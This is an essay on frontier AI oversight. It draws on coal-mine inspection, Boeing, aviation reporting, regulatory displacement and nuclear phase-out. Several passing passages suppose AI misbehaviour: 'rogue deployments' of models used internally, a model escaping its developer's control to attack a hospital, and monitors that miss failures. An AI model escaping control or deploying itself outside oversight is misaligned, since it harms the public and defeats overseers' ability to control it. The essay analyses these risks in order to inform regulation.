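Much of the public's suspicion is directed at data centres before the models they run. In the USC survey, 71% of Americans said they did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's best interest on data centres. In CNBC's survey of young adults, 60% thought construction should slow down. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, estimated that opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025.

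Residents have good reasons to object to a data centre that raises their electricity bills, uses scarce water or makes noise at night. Their county can block it by refusing planning permission, but it cannot demand a developer's safety tests. People who distrust AI companies for several reasons may therefore put their effort into planning decisions, which they can influence, even if those decisions have little to do with their greatest fear.

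Blocking a data centre does little to make models safer. Suppose the cancelled projects would have supplied 5% of a developer's computing power, and this power was doubling every six months. The developer would reach any given level of computing power only about two weeks later. The delay might be even shorter if it could build elsewhere. Two weeks could be useful if somebody used them for better tests, but a planning refusal does not require that.

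A large national campaign could have a bigger effect by making computing power scarce or expensive everywhere. It might also persuade Congress that voters care about AI. However, the measure that seemed most likely to pass before the elections was about electricity costs. Legislators can satisfy many voters who are angry about their electricity bills without finding out whether a developer's monitoring works.

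### When deadlock protects safety

Deadlock is harmful only if the law that fails would have reduced risk. In 2025, senators could not agree on what AI rules should contain, but they agreed to let states keep making them and removed a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. If the ban had passed, California's requirement to publish safety frameworks and Illinois' requirement for yearly audits might never have taken effect.

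The Obernolte–Trahan draft is harder to judge. Its freeze on state laws would probably have covered much of what California, New York and Illinois now require. But it also provided for federal audits of four leading developers twice a year, whereas Illinois requires only one audit a year, starting in 2028. Whether there was reason to regret the draft's failure depends on how thoroughly one expected the Trump administration to carry out those audits.

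Without a new law, the government may also act under existing ones. In its commentary on the Obernolte–Trahan draft, LawAI calls it a serious problem that officials were relying on legally doubtful powers that were not designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process. Officials could use such powers to stop a dangerous release or to punish a company they dislike, and a court may overturn the decision in either case.

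Deadlock also becomes more harmful as models improve. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares policymaking to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He notes that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. A law that was adequate for the earlier models could be badly out of date for the later ones, even if nobody had weakened it.

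Once a law passes, the same veto players make it hard to repeal. This helps if the law is good, but a weak federal law that overrode the states could last long after most legislators regretted it. A time limit reduces this danger. Under the three-year freeze in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, states would have regained their powers automatically unless Congress extended the freeze, whereas ending a permanent freeze would require the House, the Senate and usually the president to agree.

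## How hostile enforcement can cut off information

Safety laws need inspectors, who learn much of what they know from the people they inspect. After an accident, a manager can explain what went wrong or say nothing until a lawyer arrives. If inspectors treat every answer as evidence for a prosecution, managers have a reason to say less. The coal mines of New South Wales, Australia, are a useful case because their inspectorate went from almost never prosecuting to prosecuting regularly within a few years.

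### The mines inspectorate before and after Gretley

On November 14, 1996, water from an abandoned mine killed four men who were cutting a tunnel in the adjacent Gretley coal mine, according to the NSW Government's *Government’s Response to the Report on the Gretley Coal Mine Public Inquiry* (1998). The mine's operators had relied on a government department's badly inaccurate plans of the abandoned mine. A judge later ruled that the operators should have checked the plans for themselves.

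Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, compared the inspectorate before and after the disaster. In the seven years before it, 33 people died in the state's coal mines, and none of the deaths led to a prosecution. When Gunningham studied the inspectorate in the 1980s, inspectors routinely warned the managers of an asbestos mine before visiting, which gave the managers time to hide the worst breaches. Mining companies liked this approach, and some observers thought it amounted to regulatory capture.

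After the disaster, the main mining union pressed a sympathetic state government for tougher enforcement. The government created an investigations unit staffed mostly by former police officers, and in 1999 it adopted a formal enforcement policy. By August 2008 the state had won 33 prosecutions under that policy. The defendants included individual managers, and prosecutors did not have to prove that a manager had been reckless.

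To find out how this had affected relations with the industry, Gunningham and Sinclair conducted 151 interviews at 13 mine sites belonging to three companies, about half with managers and half with workers. They also interviewed 12 people in corporate management, ten inspectors and eight union officials. Most interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the researchers promised anonymity.

Managers and inspectors agreed that mines had become much less willing to share information. One inspector recalled that mines used to answer questions and hand over documents freely, but estimated that managers now refused to talk without a lawyer 10 to 20% of the time. Companies had also begun to involve lawyers from the start of their own accident investigations, which had been very rare before Gretley. One mining company told a state review that the lessons of fatal accidents reached other mines more than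 two years late, because everyone involved kept quiet until the court case was over.

Inspectors became more guarded too. Many stopped giving practical advice because they feared a company would later cite it in its defence. Inspectors also began to investigate incidents in which nobody had been badly hurt, and one interviewee thought this might discourage people from reporting them. Reports of these near misses help inspectors find a danger before it kills anyone.

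### What the interviews leave uncertain

Gunningham and Sinclair concede that there is "no credible statistical evidence" of how the mistrust affected safety. Too few miners died each year for deaths to show a trend, and injury figures were unreliable. The state had no computerised record of incidents before Gretley, so nobody could check whether mines reported fewer afterwards. Safety did not improve in step with prosecutions, but any benefit might have taken years to appear.

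Managers also had an interest in blaming the prosecutions. They were the ones who risked criminal conviction, and their industry was campaigning to weaken the law. The coal industry's research programme paid for part of the study. Inspectors had less reason to exaggerate, so their agreement is better evidence, although some resented the new investigations unit. The mining union still wanted vigorous enforcement. Gunningham and Sinclair report that corporate managers, inspectors and most people at the mines thought mistrust was harming safety, but they do not list the union officials as sharing this view.

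Price's industry report on the same research, in *ACARP*, described around 150 interviews at 10 mines in New South Wales and Queensland. If these were largely the same interviews, some of the miners worked under a different state's inspectorate.

The mistrust had other causes besides prosecution. Companies believed that the department had broken informal promises about new regulations, and some inspectors had quoted managers' private remarks in official letters. Inspectors suspected senior executives of covering up flaws and cutting staff.

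The most persuasive evidence comes from differences among the inspectors. Most engineering inspectors kept the trust of the mines' engineers. They held open meetings, usually every three months, where engineers could raise problems without fear of prosecution and nobody took minutes. Attendance was reportedly 95 to 100%. A minority of the other inspectors also kept good relations by starting with advice and becoming tough only when a mine refused to cooperate. All the inspectors worked under the same law and in the same department, which suggests that an inspector's own conduct made a difference. The engineers may also have had less to fear from prosecution than the mine managers did.

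None of this makes the old approach attractive. Managers talked freely to inspectors before 1996, and miners kept dying.

### Boeing and the cost of too much trust

A regulator can also lose information by trusting a company too much, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did when it let Boeing certify most of its own work on the 737 MAX. The Boeing employees who acted as the FAA's representatives were supposed to protect the regulator's interests while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

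Both of the aircraft's fatal crashes involved new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The final report of the US House transportation committee, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Safety assessments assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

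The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, in which 39% of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The mine managers feared the state, but Boeing's representatives feared their employer, so a friendlier regulator would not have helped them. They needed a way to reach the FAA without going through Boeing's managers, and protection if they used it.

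### The hidden costs of control

In "The Hidden Costs of Control" (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested whether control itself makes people less cooperative. They paired participants as a principal and an agent. The agent had 120 points and chose how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum or leave the choice free. A purely selfish agent would give exactly the minimum, or nothing if there was none, so a selfish principal who expected this would always set a minimum.

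| Minimum available to the principal | Average given when free | Average given when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |

When principals could impose a minimum of 10, those who left the agent free earned 46 points on average, and those who imposed the minimum earned 35. The minimum made the most selfish agents give more, but many generous agents responded by giving less. Agents often said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. A minimum of 20 was high enough to make up for the lost generosity.

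Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) later repeated the two lower-minimum versions four times with 476 participants, and their results largely conflicted with the original ones. Control still made some people less generous, but usually not by enough to outweigh what the principal gained from the minimum.

The effect also depends on how people interpret the control. Falk and Kosfeld found that agents gave more when the experimenters had fixed the minimum than when the principal had chosen it. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (2011) found that control reduced agents' motivation less when it did not single out one agent. This finding supports Braithwaite's proposal to build distrust into rules that cover everyone. An annual audit of every frontier developer should cause less resentment than an audit of one company that an official dislikes.

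These experiments involve small gifts between strangers and gave participants no chance to hide a dangerous fact. A mine manager who refuses to talk may feel insulted, but he may also be following his lawyer's advice. Applying a rule to everyone reduces the insult but not the legal risk.

### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate only if it fails. They pictured the options as a pyramid, with the mildest and most common at the bottom:

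1. The regulator explains the problem and tries to persuade the company to fix it.
2. If the company does not act, the regulator sends a formal warning.
3. If the warning fails, the regulator seeks a civil penalty.
4. For continued or serious defiance, the state brings a criminal prosecution.
5. The regulator suspends the company's licence.
6. The regulator revokes the licence, which closes the business.

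A company that starts to cooperate faces milder enforcement again, much as in tit-for-tat. The threat of severe penalties makes persuasion more effective, because a company that knows the regulator can close it has a good reason to settle early. The regulator can then save its inspectors and lawyers for the few companies that resist.

Suppose a regulator learns that an AI developer is not monitoring some of its agents. It might first agree a date for extending the monitoring, then issue a public warning if the developer missed that date, and then impose a fine. New York could not go much further, since its RAISE Act caps the fine for a repeated violation at $3 million and creates no licence to suspend. A developer that can easily afford the harshest penalty has little reason to act on a polite request. The EU has a stronger final step, because the European Commission can demand that a provider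 restrict or withdraw a model and can fine it for refusing.

Starting gently is also a poor rule when the first failure could be catastrophic. If a regulator found that a developer was about to release a model with a serious, known danger, it would need to stop the release before discussing anything else. The pyramid works better for faults that leave time for a second step, such as incomplete monitoring of a model that is not yet very capable.

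Gunningham proposed that the decision to prosecute should depend on how much risk the company created, whether it had ignored earlier warnings, and how blameworthy it was. Whether anyone had been hurt would matter less. Under these criteria, a developer that repeatedly ignored advice to secure its model weights could be penalized before anyone stole them. A developer that made an honest mistake and reported it would usually escape prosecution, even if the mistake had done harm. Gunningham and Sinclair thought a few well-chosen prosecutions a year could be enough, because deterrence depends on how likely companies think punishment is.

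Politics may prevent a regulator from keeping to this middle course. The legal scholar Christine Parker calls this the "compliance trap". If a regulator imposes penalties that an industry considers unjust, the industry lobbies politicians to weaken the regulator, but if the regulator avoids conflict, it changes nothing. In New South Wales, the prosecution of individual managers provoked the strongest reaction. A criminal trial can ruin a manager's life, while a fine of a few hundred thousand dollars hardly affects a multinational company. The fines in California's and New York's AI laws fall on companies, so they are unlikely to frighten engineers into silence in the same way.

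### Protected reporting

Aviation offers a way to collect information from people who fear punishment. In December 1974 an airline crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction and hit a hill, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same kind of mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf.

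A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, add the account to a public database and issue an alert if the danger is urgent. The FAA may not use the report as evidence against the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will normally waive any fine or suspension, provided that the person reported the violation to NASA within ten days.

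The protection does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, or cases in which the person lacked the competence to do the job. It also does not apply if the FAA has found that the person broke the rules in the previous five years. Even when it applies, the FAA can record that a violation took place. Because reporting is voluntary, researchers cannot use the reports to measure how common a problem is.

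AI legislation mixes the two functions that aviation separated. In Illinois, incident reports go to both the attorney general and the emergency agency. In New York, the state can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, and an honest report could reveal that it had done so. A developer's lawyers would therefore have good reason to keep each report as short as the law permits.

Copying the aviation system directly would weaken deterrence, because a company could save millions by skipping a safety test, report it in return for immunity, and keep the money. Forgiving a pilot who misunderstands an instruction has little effect on deterrence, since the pilot gains nothing from the mistake and may die of it. An AI version should therefore protect the engineer who sends the report but leave the company liable. Reports would also be hard to make anonymous, because there are so few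 frontier developers that a description of an unusual model or test could identify the company immediately.

Calls to make AI breaches public may conflict with confidential reporting. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the two deep learning pioneers joined about 400 scientists in an October 2026 letter, which called for an international AI regulator and for companies to disclose AI breaches publicly. Public disclosure suits cases where an agent has accessed people's data, because those people need to know who was responsible. Near misses can be reported confidentially, since other developers can learn from them without knowing whose model was involved.

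### Do AI companies disclose less after criticism?

The frontier AI laws are too new for a before-and-after study like the one in New South Wales. The best available evidence concerns voluntary access, and it is mixed. METR criticised several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, and Anthropic later gave METR's staff wider access. OpenAI restricted outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident to one week of activity, but it set that limit before they had found anything, so it was not retaliating for their findings.

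Anthropic's response shows that criticism does not always lead a company to restrict access. It is weaker evidence about hostile enforcement, because METR cannot fine anybody and a company may gain credit for giving its critics access. Anthropic might have responded differently if an attorney general had used METR's findings in court.

A less encouraging precedent comes from Meta, which also develops advanced AI models. Meta owned CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which Facebook posts attracted the most reactions, comments and shares. Journalists used it to report that posts by right-wing commentators often dominated the rankings, which annoyed some executives. In 2021 the company broke up the team behind the tool, as Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that year, and in August 2024 it closed the tool. The replacement was open only to approved academic and non-profit researchers, which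 excluded most news organisations. Meta argued that CrowdTangle gave a misleading picture of what people saw and that the new tool contained fuller data. Whatever the motive, many of the people who had published embarrassing findings lost access.

A law giving assessors a right to a developer's records could help prevent this, and it would be easier to enforce in AI than in a coal mine because computers log much of what a model does. But the New South Wales inspectors had legal powers too, and one said that without frank answers, an investigation took longer and might never reach the root cause. When logs show that a monitor missed something, an engineer may know what they don't record, such as that colleagues had doubted the monitor for months or that nobody had read its alerts.

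### Bengio's call to leave

Distrust could also reduce the flow of information if it leads to resignations among the people most likely to report problems. On October 8, Yoshua Bengio (2026) published an open letter to researchers at frontier developers, under a headline urging those who prioritised safety to leave. He had told the UN Security Council in September that companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

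In the letter, Bengio argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it could conflict with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He did not expect governments to regulate in time. For years he had played down warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing the research he loved, and he feared that others were now doing the same. He wanted some of them to join organisations such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

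Bengio acknowledged the main drawback of leaving when he wrote that there were real reasons to stay, including access to "vastly more information and resources than the public". He said he was not judging those who stayed, and asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to be part of the effort.

The blogger Scott Alexander criticised a broader version of this position, which he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to the summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that a global pause would be best but probably will not happen. Humanity's chances would then depend heavily on whether the companies that build the most powerful systems care about making them safe, and those chances get worse if safety-minded people have all resigned. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's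 later clarification that his second choice, after a pause that includes governments, is for the most safety-minded companies to agree among themselves to pause.

Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause probably will not happen and that much of humanity's chance of a good outcome lies in a future without one, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks that resigning with a public warning raises awareness, and that moderate versions of the strategy probably help even without a pause, though he is unsure. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects more fundamentally in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that letting "good" companies race ahead so that they can make AI safe amounts to the same plan as an openly nationalist race for dominance.

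Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop research on more capable models and move the people who did it to alignment and products. The company could resume training if others did not follow. This would keep the safety-minded staff Alexander worried about losing, but the company would have to decide to do it, and Bengio was addressing individuals who may have no power over that decision.

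### Who would be left to report problems

When safety staff resign, the public loses more information if they would have spoken up had they stayed. In a hypothetical example, 20 employees know of a serious flaw that their company is hiding. Ten are safety researchers who each have a 20% chance of reporting it to a regulator, and the other ten each have a 2% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 91%. If the researchers resign before the flaw appears and their replacements each have a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance falls to about 33%.

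But the researchers may be less outspoken than that. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, as saying that many colleagues had accepted the race and simply tried to make their own work safe. If this acceptance reduced each researcher's chance of reporting the flaw to 4%, the total chance of a report would be about 46% with them there, and their departure would lower it by much less.

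Some staff do speak publicly without leaving. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, key members of Anthropic's staff endorsed his view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. But endorsing a general warning is easier than reporting a specific failure, because it reveals no confidential information.

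Closeness to the companies can also silence people who do not work for them. Douglas (2026), in *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, argues that AI safety researchers try too hard to stay on good terms with frontier developers, and that junior researchers are cautious about criticising them. Funding, office space and mentors often come through people with ties to the companies. Douglas offers these as personal observations and has not measured the effect, but they describe how information can be lost without any hostility.

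Someone who resigns can take useful knowledge to an outside assessor. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. A former insider knows which records to request and which reassuring answers to doubt. That knowledge goes out of date as the company changes its systems, so METR would still need current employees willing to talk.

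California's whistleblower provisions also mainly protect safety staff. If most of those staff followed Bengio's advice, the state would have to rely more on people who know less about the dangers and may have no protection if they report them.

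## When strict oversight moves development elsewhere

A company that dislikes its inspectors can tell them less, as the mine managers in New South Wales did, or move its work to a place where nobody inspects it. Unlike a coal mine, an AI developer can move its staff and computers to another country, and critics of AI regulation often warn that developers will. If enough of the work moved, the world could become more dangerous even if the rules made every remaining developer safer.

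### Four kinds of displacement

The warning that strict oversight moves development elsewhere covers four events. The simplest is a company moving its headquarters, its researchers or the training of its models to another state or country. Such a move is easy for outsiders to notice and expensive for a frontier developer, which relies on scarce specialists who have homes and other possible employers nearby.

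A developer can also keep its offices where they are but build its next data centre abroad. It announces no departure, so researchers can detect the shift in investment only by estimating what the company would have built at home without the rule.

A developer may respond to strict oversight by withholding a product from that market while continuing to build the model in the same place as before. Customers in that market lose the product's benefits and avoid the harm that ordinary use might do them. They are still exposed to a catastrophe, because a model that escaped its developer's control could attack a hospital in a country where it was never sold.

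Finally, even if no company relocates, strict oversight may slow companies at home enough for a foreign rival to win their customers or overtake them technically. People who fear catastrophe tend to worry most about this outcome, because the new leader might be less careful. It is also hard to attribute this outcome to regulation with confidence, since rivals catch up for many other reasons.

A delayed product launch in Europe is poor evidence that AI laboratories will leave, and Chinese developers could take the lead even if laboratories in San Francisco stay busy.

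### Why rules about sales are harder to escape

Moving out of a territory frees a developer from rules that apply only to companies based there, but not from rules that apply to everyone who sells there, unless it also gives up those sales.

Suppose a safety rule costs a developer $50 million a year. If the rule covers only companies based in one state, a move that costs $200 million pays for itself in four years. If it covers everyone who sells in the state, moving saves nothing. To avoid the rule, the developer would have to give up its customers there, and if they bring in $500 million of profit a year, it will pay the $50 million. A small country has less leverage, because if customers there brought in only $30 million a year, the developer would do better to withdraw.

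The EU's carbon border charge applies to certain imports and is meant to stop factories from moving abroad to avoid the EU's carbon price. As VoxEU explains, producers supplying the EU pay the same price wherever they are. The EU's AI Act likewise covers providers in the European market whether or not they have an office there.

Rules about AI sales have a weakness, because a developer can use a model internally for months before selling it. The small "rogue deployments" that METR thought plausible in early 2026 could begin then. A territory can still make sales conditional on the developer's earlier conduct, for instance by demanding records of internal use, but a developer that never sells there can ignore those conditions. The territory also can't easily stop residents from downloading a foreign model with published weights, since there may be no seller it can fine.

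### How much movement cancels the benefit

A simple formula shows when displacement outweighs the gain at home. Set total risk without oversight at 1. Oversight cuts the risk from each unit of activity that stays by a share *r*. A share *s* of activity moves abroad, where each unit carries *m* times the risk of unregulated activity at home. Total risk is then

(1 − *s*)(1 − *r*) + *sm*.

Oversight reduces total risk if this is less than 1, which simplifies to *s*(*m* + *r* − 1) < *r*. If *m* + *r* is 1 or less, activity abroad is at least as safe as regulated activity at home, so oversight helps however much moves. If *m* + *r* exceeds 1, oversight helps only as long as

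*s* < *r*/(*m* + *r* − 1).

The table gives the largest share that can move before the benefit disappears.

| Risk reduction at home (*r*) | Abroad as risky as unregulated home (*m* = 1) | *m* = 1.5 | *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 17% | 5% |
| 30% | 100% | 37.5% | 13% |
| 60% | 100% | 55% | 23% |

Suppose a law cuts the risk from AI development at home by 30%, and the same activity abroad is three times as risky as it was at home before the law. If 10% of activity moves abroad, total risk falls by only 7%. If 20% moves, total risk rises by 16%.

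The worst kind of rule places a heavy burden on companies and does little for safety, because it gives them a strong reason to leave while *r* stays low. A thorough audit that delays a launch by three weeks may be better than a superficial one that delays it by two.

The formula treats all activity as equally risky, but the most careless developer may have the strongest reason to leave. Suppose one company does 10% of the work and causes 40% of the risk, and only that company moves, to a place where it becomes 1.5 times as dangerous. If *r* is 0.3, the risk from the others falls from 0.6 to 0.42, while the risk from the company that moved rises from 0.4 to 0.6. Total risk is then 1.02, slightly higher than the 1.0 without oversight, so *s* should measure the share of risk that moves rather than the share of activity.

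The formula also leaves out changes in the speed of development. A law that delayed each new generation of models by two months would give safety researchers two more months to prepare, but it could also do harm if foreign developers hurried because they saw a chance to overtake.

Foreign governments may also copy the rules. If *m* were 3 and the other country adopted rules that cut its risk by 30%, *m* would fall to 2.1, and the share that could safely move would rise from 13% to 21%. American states have copied one another in this way. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that in 2026 the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws jointly called on companies to agree to pace frontier development, with independent verification. A developer would gain little by moving from one of these states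 to another.

### What polluting industries did

Nobody has measured *s* for frontier AI, but economists have studied a similar question for decades. The pollution-haven hypothesis holds that strict environmental rules drive dirty industries to countries with lax ones. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed the evidence and found that such rules can significantly affect trade and the location of factories in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. It also found that these effects were small compared with general trends in production.

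Displacement can be serious in one industry even when it is small on average. In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen studied the recycling of car batteries, which releases lead. In early 2009 the US cut its limit on airborne lead by a factor of ten, while Mexico kept its limit at the old American level. Airborne lead fell by 44% near the affected American plants, but American exports of used batteries to Mexico quadrupled by the end of 2014. Between 2008 and 2013 the value added by Mexican recycling plants grew by 243%, while in similar Mexican industries it fell by about 2%.

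Tanaka and colleagues tested whether this harmed anyone by comparing babies born to mothers living within two miles of a Mexican plant with babies born two to four miles away. The share with low birthweight, which had been 9.5%, rose by 2 percentage points near the plants relative to areas farther away. Mothers who used the health ministry's hospitals tend to be poorer, and among them the share rose by 4.8 points from 12.8%. There was no significant effect among mothers who used other hospitals.

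The study shows that modest costs can move an industry. By one estimate, meeting the new limit would have cost 14 American plants a total of $9.6 million a year, or about $690,000 each. Batteries were easy to send across the border, and Mexico already had plants that could take them. The study does not establish that the American rule did more harm than good overall. Mexico did not systematically measure airborne lead outside its capital, so nobody can compare total exposure before and after.

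The evidence on carbon prices is mixed. In *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024) followed more than 1,500 multinational companies with almost 16,000 African subsidiaries from 2010 to 2019. France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not. Emissions around French-owned subsidiaries then rose about 2.4% more than those around German-owned ones. Across all the companies, European carbon prices had a larger effect in African countries with weaker environmental rules. The companies invested less at home, but their total investment barely changed, which suggests they moved some of it abroad. Few subsidiaries report their own emissions, so Känzig and colleagues inferred them from data on the area around each site.

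Other researchers studied companies under the EU's carbon market, which makes large emitters pay for permits. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2025), in *Environmental policy and investment location*, estimated that companies with energy-intensive technology were more likely to invest outside the area the market covers. But Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* describes a study that used confidential records from Germany's central bank and found no such increase for the vast majority of internationally active German companies. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, cites research that found French manufacturers cut their emissions substantially without losing competitiveness.

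These results are consistent if only some industries can relocate easily, and AI developers can in some respects. A developer can serve a customer on another continent over the internet, which is much easier than sending batteries by lorry. But it needs huge numbers of chips, a large supply of electricity and researchers who may not want to move. The direct cost of a safety audit is tiny for a company with billions in revenue. Delay is more likely to make a developer leave, so regulators who want to limit displacement should worry more about how long their checks take than about the fee.

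### When one danger replaces another

Strict rules can raise risk even if no company moves, because people replace what the government restricts with something that may be more dangerous. Germany's phase-out of nuclear power is the best-measured example. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, about 250,000 Germans joined protests against nuclear power. The government closed eight of its seventeen reactors that year and two more by 2017.

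Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data to predict what each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated that the closures removed 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Power plants replaced 28.5 of these by burning more hard coal, and imports replaced another 10. They estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year and put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from these deaths.

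The number of deaths is uncertain. Jarvis and colleagues also used a second method, based on pollution monitors near the plants, and estimated the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion. At their value of $7.9 million per life, that implies about 540 deaths a year. They preferred the higher estimate because it covered more pollutants and relied on better modelling of how pollution spreads, while the lower one counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. In a revised version published in a journal, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the total cost at €3 to €8 billion a year.

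The closures also reduced the risk of an accident. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima would cost $330 to $750 billion over forty years. To justify a cost of $12 billion a year, the closures would have had to prevent a $750 billion accident about once every 62 years. If the cost was €3 billion a year, preventing one every 250 years would be enough, treating euros and dollars as equal. In the published study, they still conclude that the phase-out looks worthwhile only to someone who significantly overestimates the risk or cost of an accident.

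In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that people may lack information about its costs and benefits. Nuclear accidents are visible and many Germans remember Chernobyl, but a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power station. Public distrust of nuclear power changed policy, and the resulting pollution attracted much less attention.

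Something similar could happen in AI if a regulator held back a closely monitored model and its customers turned to a downloadable one whose safeguards they could remove. Before blocking a model, a regulator should ask what people will use instead. The answer might still favour blocking it, because the substitute may be an older model too weak to cause the disaster the regulator fears, whereas coal was already known to kill people every year.

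### Threats to leave California

In 2024, one of the main arguments against SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, was that it would push AI development out of the state. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in an open letter, quoted by Fortune (2024), that the bill would have a "chilling effect" on AI investment and expansion. On August 21, OpenAI wrote to state senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill would lead California's engineers and entrepreneurs "to leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". OpenAI had also paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices, according to an anonymous source in Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*.

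Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the threat to relocate a "tired argument" because his bill covered any company serving Californians, wherever it was based. A developer that moved to Texas would have had to follow the same rules unless it also gave up its Californian customers. His reply addresses relocation but not the claim that the bill would reduce investment, since investors might put less money into AI companies everywhere if all of them faced the same costs.

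Because of the veto, nobody could test the prediction. Under SB 53, the milder law that followed, the industry kept growing in San Francisco. *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (The Real Deal, 2026) reported that tenants leased about 6.4 million square feet in the city in roughly the first half of 2026, largely because of AI companies. In July, *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand* (Dina, 2026) reported that AI firms accounted for 46% of American tech companies' demand for offices, with a quarter of it in one San Francisco district.

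Kaufman (2026), in *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk*, reports that Anthropic had 17,000 square feet in San Francisco in 2023 and now has nearly a million, including a building on a 13-year lease that it will occupy in stages during 2027. Its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026. OpenAI's hardware venture with the designer Jony Ive has leased another 115,000 square feet downtown, Maxwell (2026) reported in November in *OpenAI and Jony Ive Expand AI Hardware Venture*.

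These figures show that SB 53 did not drive the companies away, but they don't show whether SB 1047 would have. They also cover only offices, and the companies already train models in data centres far from San Francisco, so some investment could have left California without reducing office staff there. The companies might also have grown faster without any law, although it is hard to see how Anthropic could have hired much faster.

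OpenAI tried to persuade California rather than leave. In August 2025, its head of global affairs sent Governor Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asking the state to treat developers that followed certain federal or international frameworks as complying with state law.

The following month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California because the attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating the company's restructuring plan. OpenAI denied having any plans to leave, according to *OpenAI denies that it's weighing a 'last-ditch' California exit amid regulatory pressure*. About $19 billion of its funding depended on the restructuring, far more than it would cost to write a safety framework. In October Bonta allowed the plan to proceed and said OpenAI had committed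 to staying in the state. A regulator whose approval is valuable to a company can therefore sometimes bargain for it to stay.

### Products withheld from Europe

In Europe, displacement has meant late products. Google released its chatbot Bard in the US and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information about privacy. Apple launched AI features in the US in October 2024 and brought them to European iPhones about five months later, blaming an EU competition law for the delay. Meta's AI assistant arrived in the EU in March 2025, some 18 months after its American launch, after a dispute over using Europeans' posts as training data. Meta also refused to license some of its image-handling models to European companies.

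Privacy and competition law caused most of these delays. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, so they cannot have been the direct cause, though Meta complained more broadly that European regulation was unpredictable. The delays did not move development elsewhere, since the companies built the same models in the same places. Europeans got some products later, and occasionally the products were better. For instance, Google gave users more control over their data before it launched Bard in Europe.

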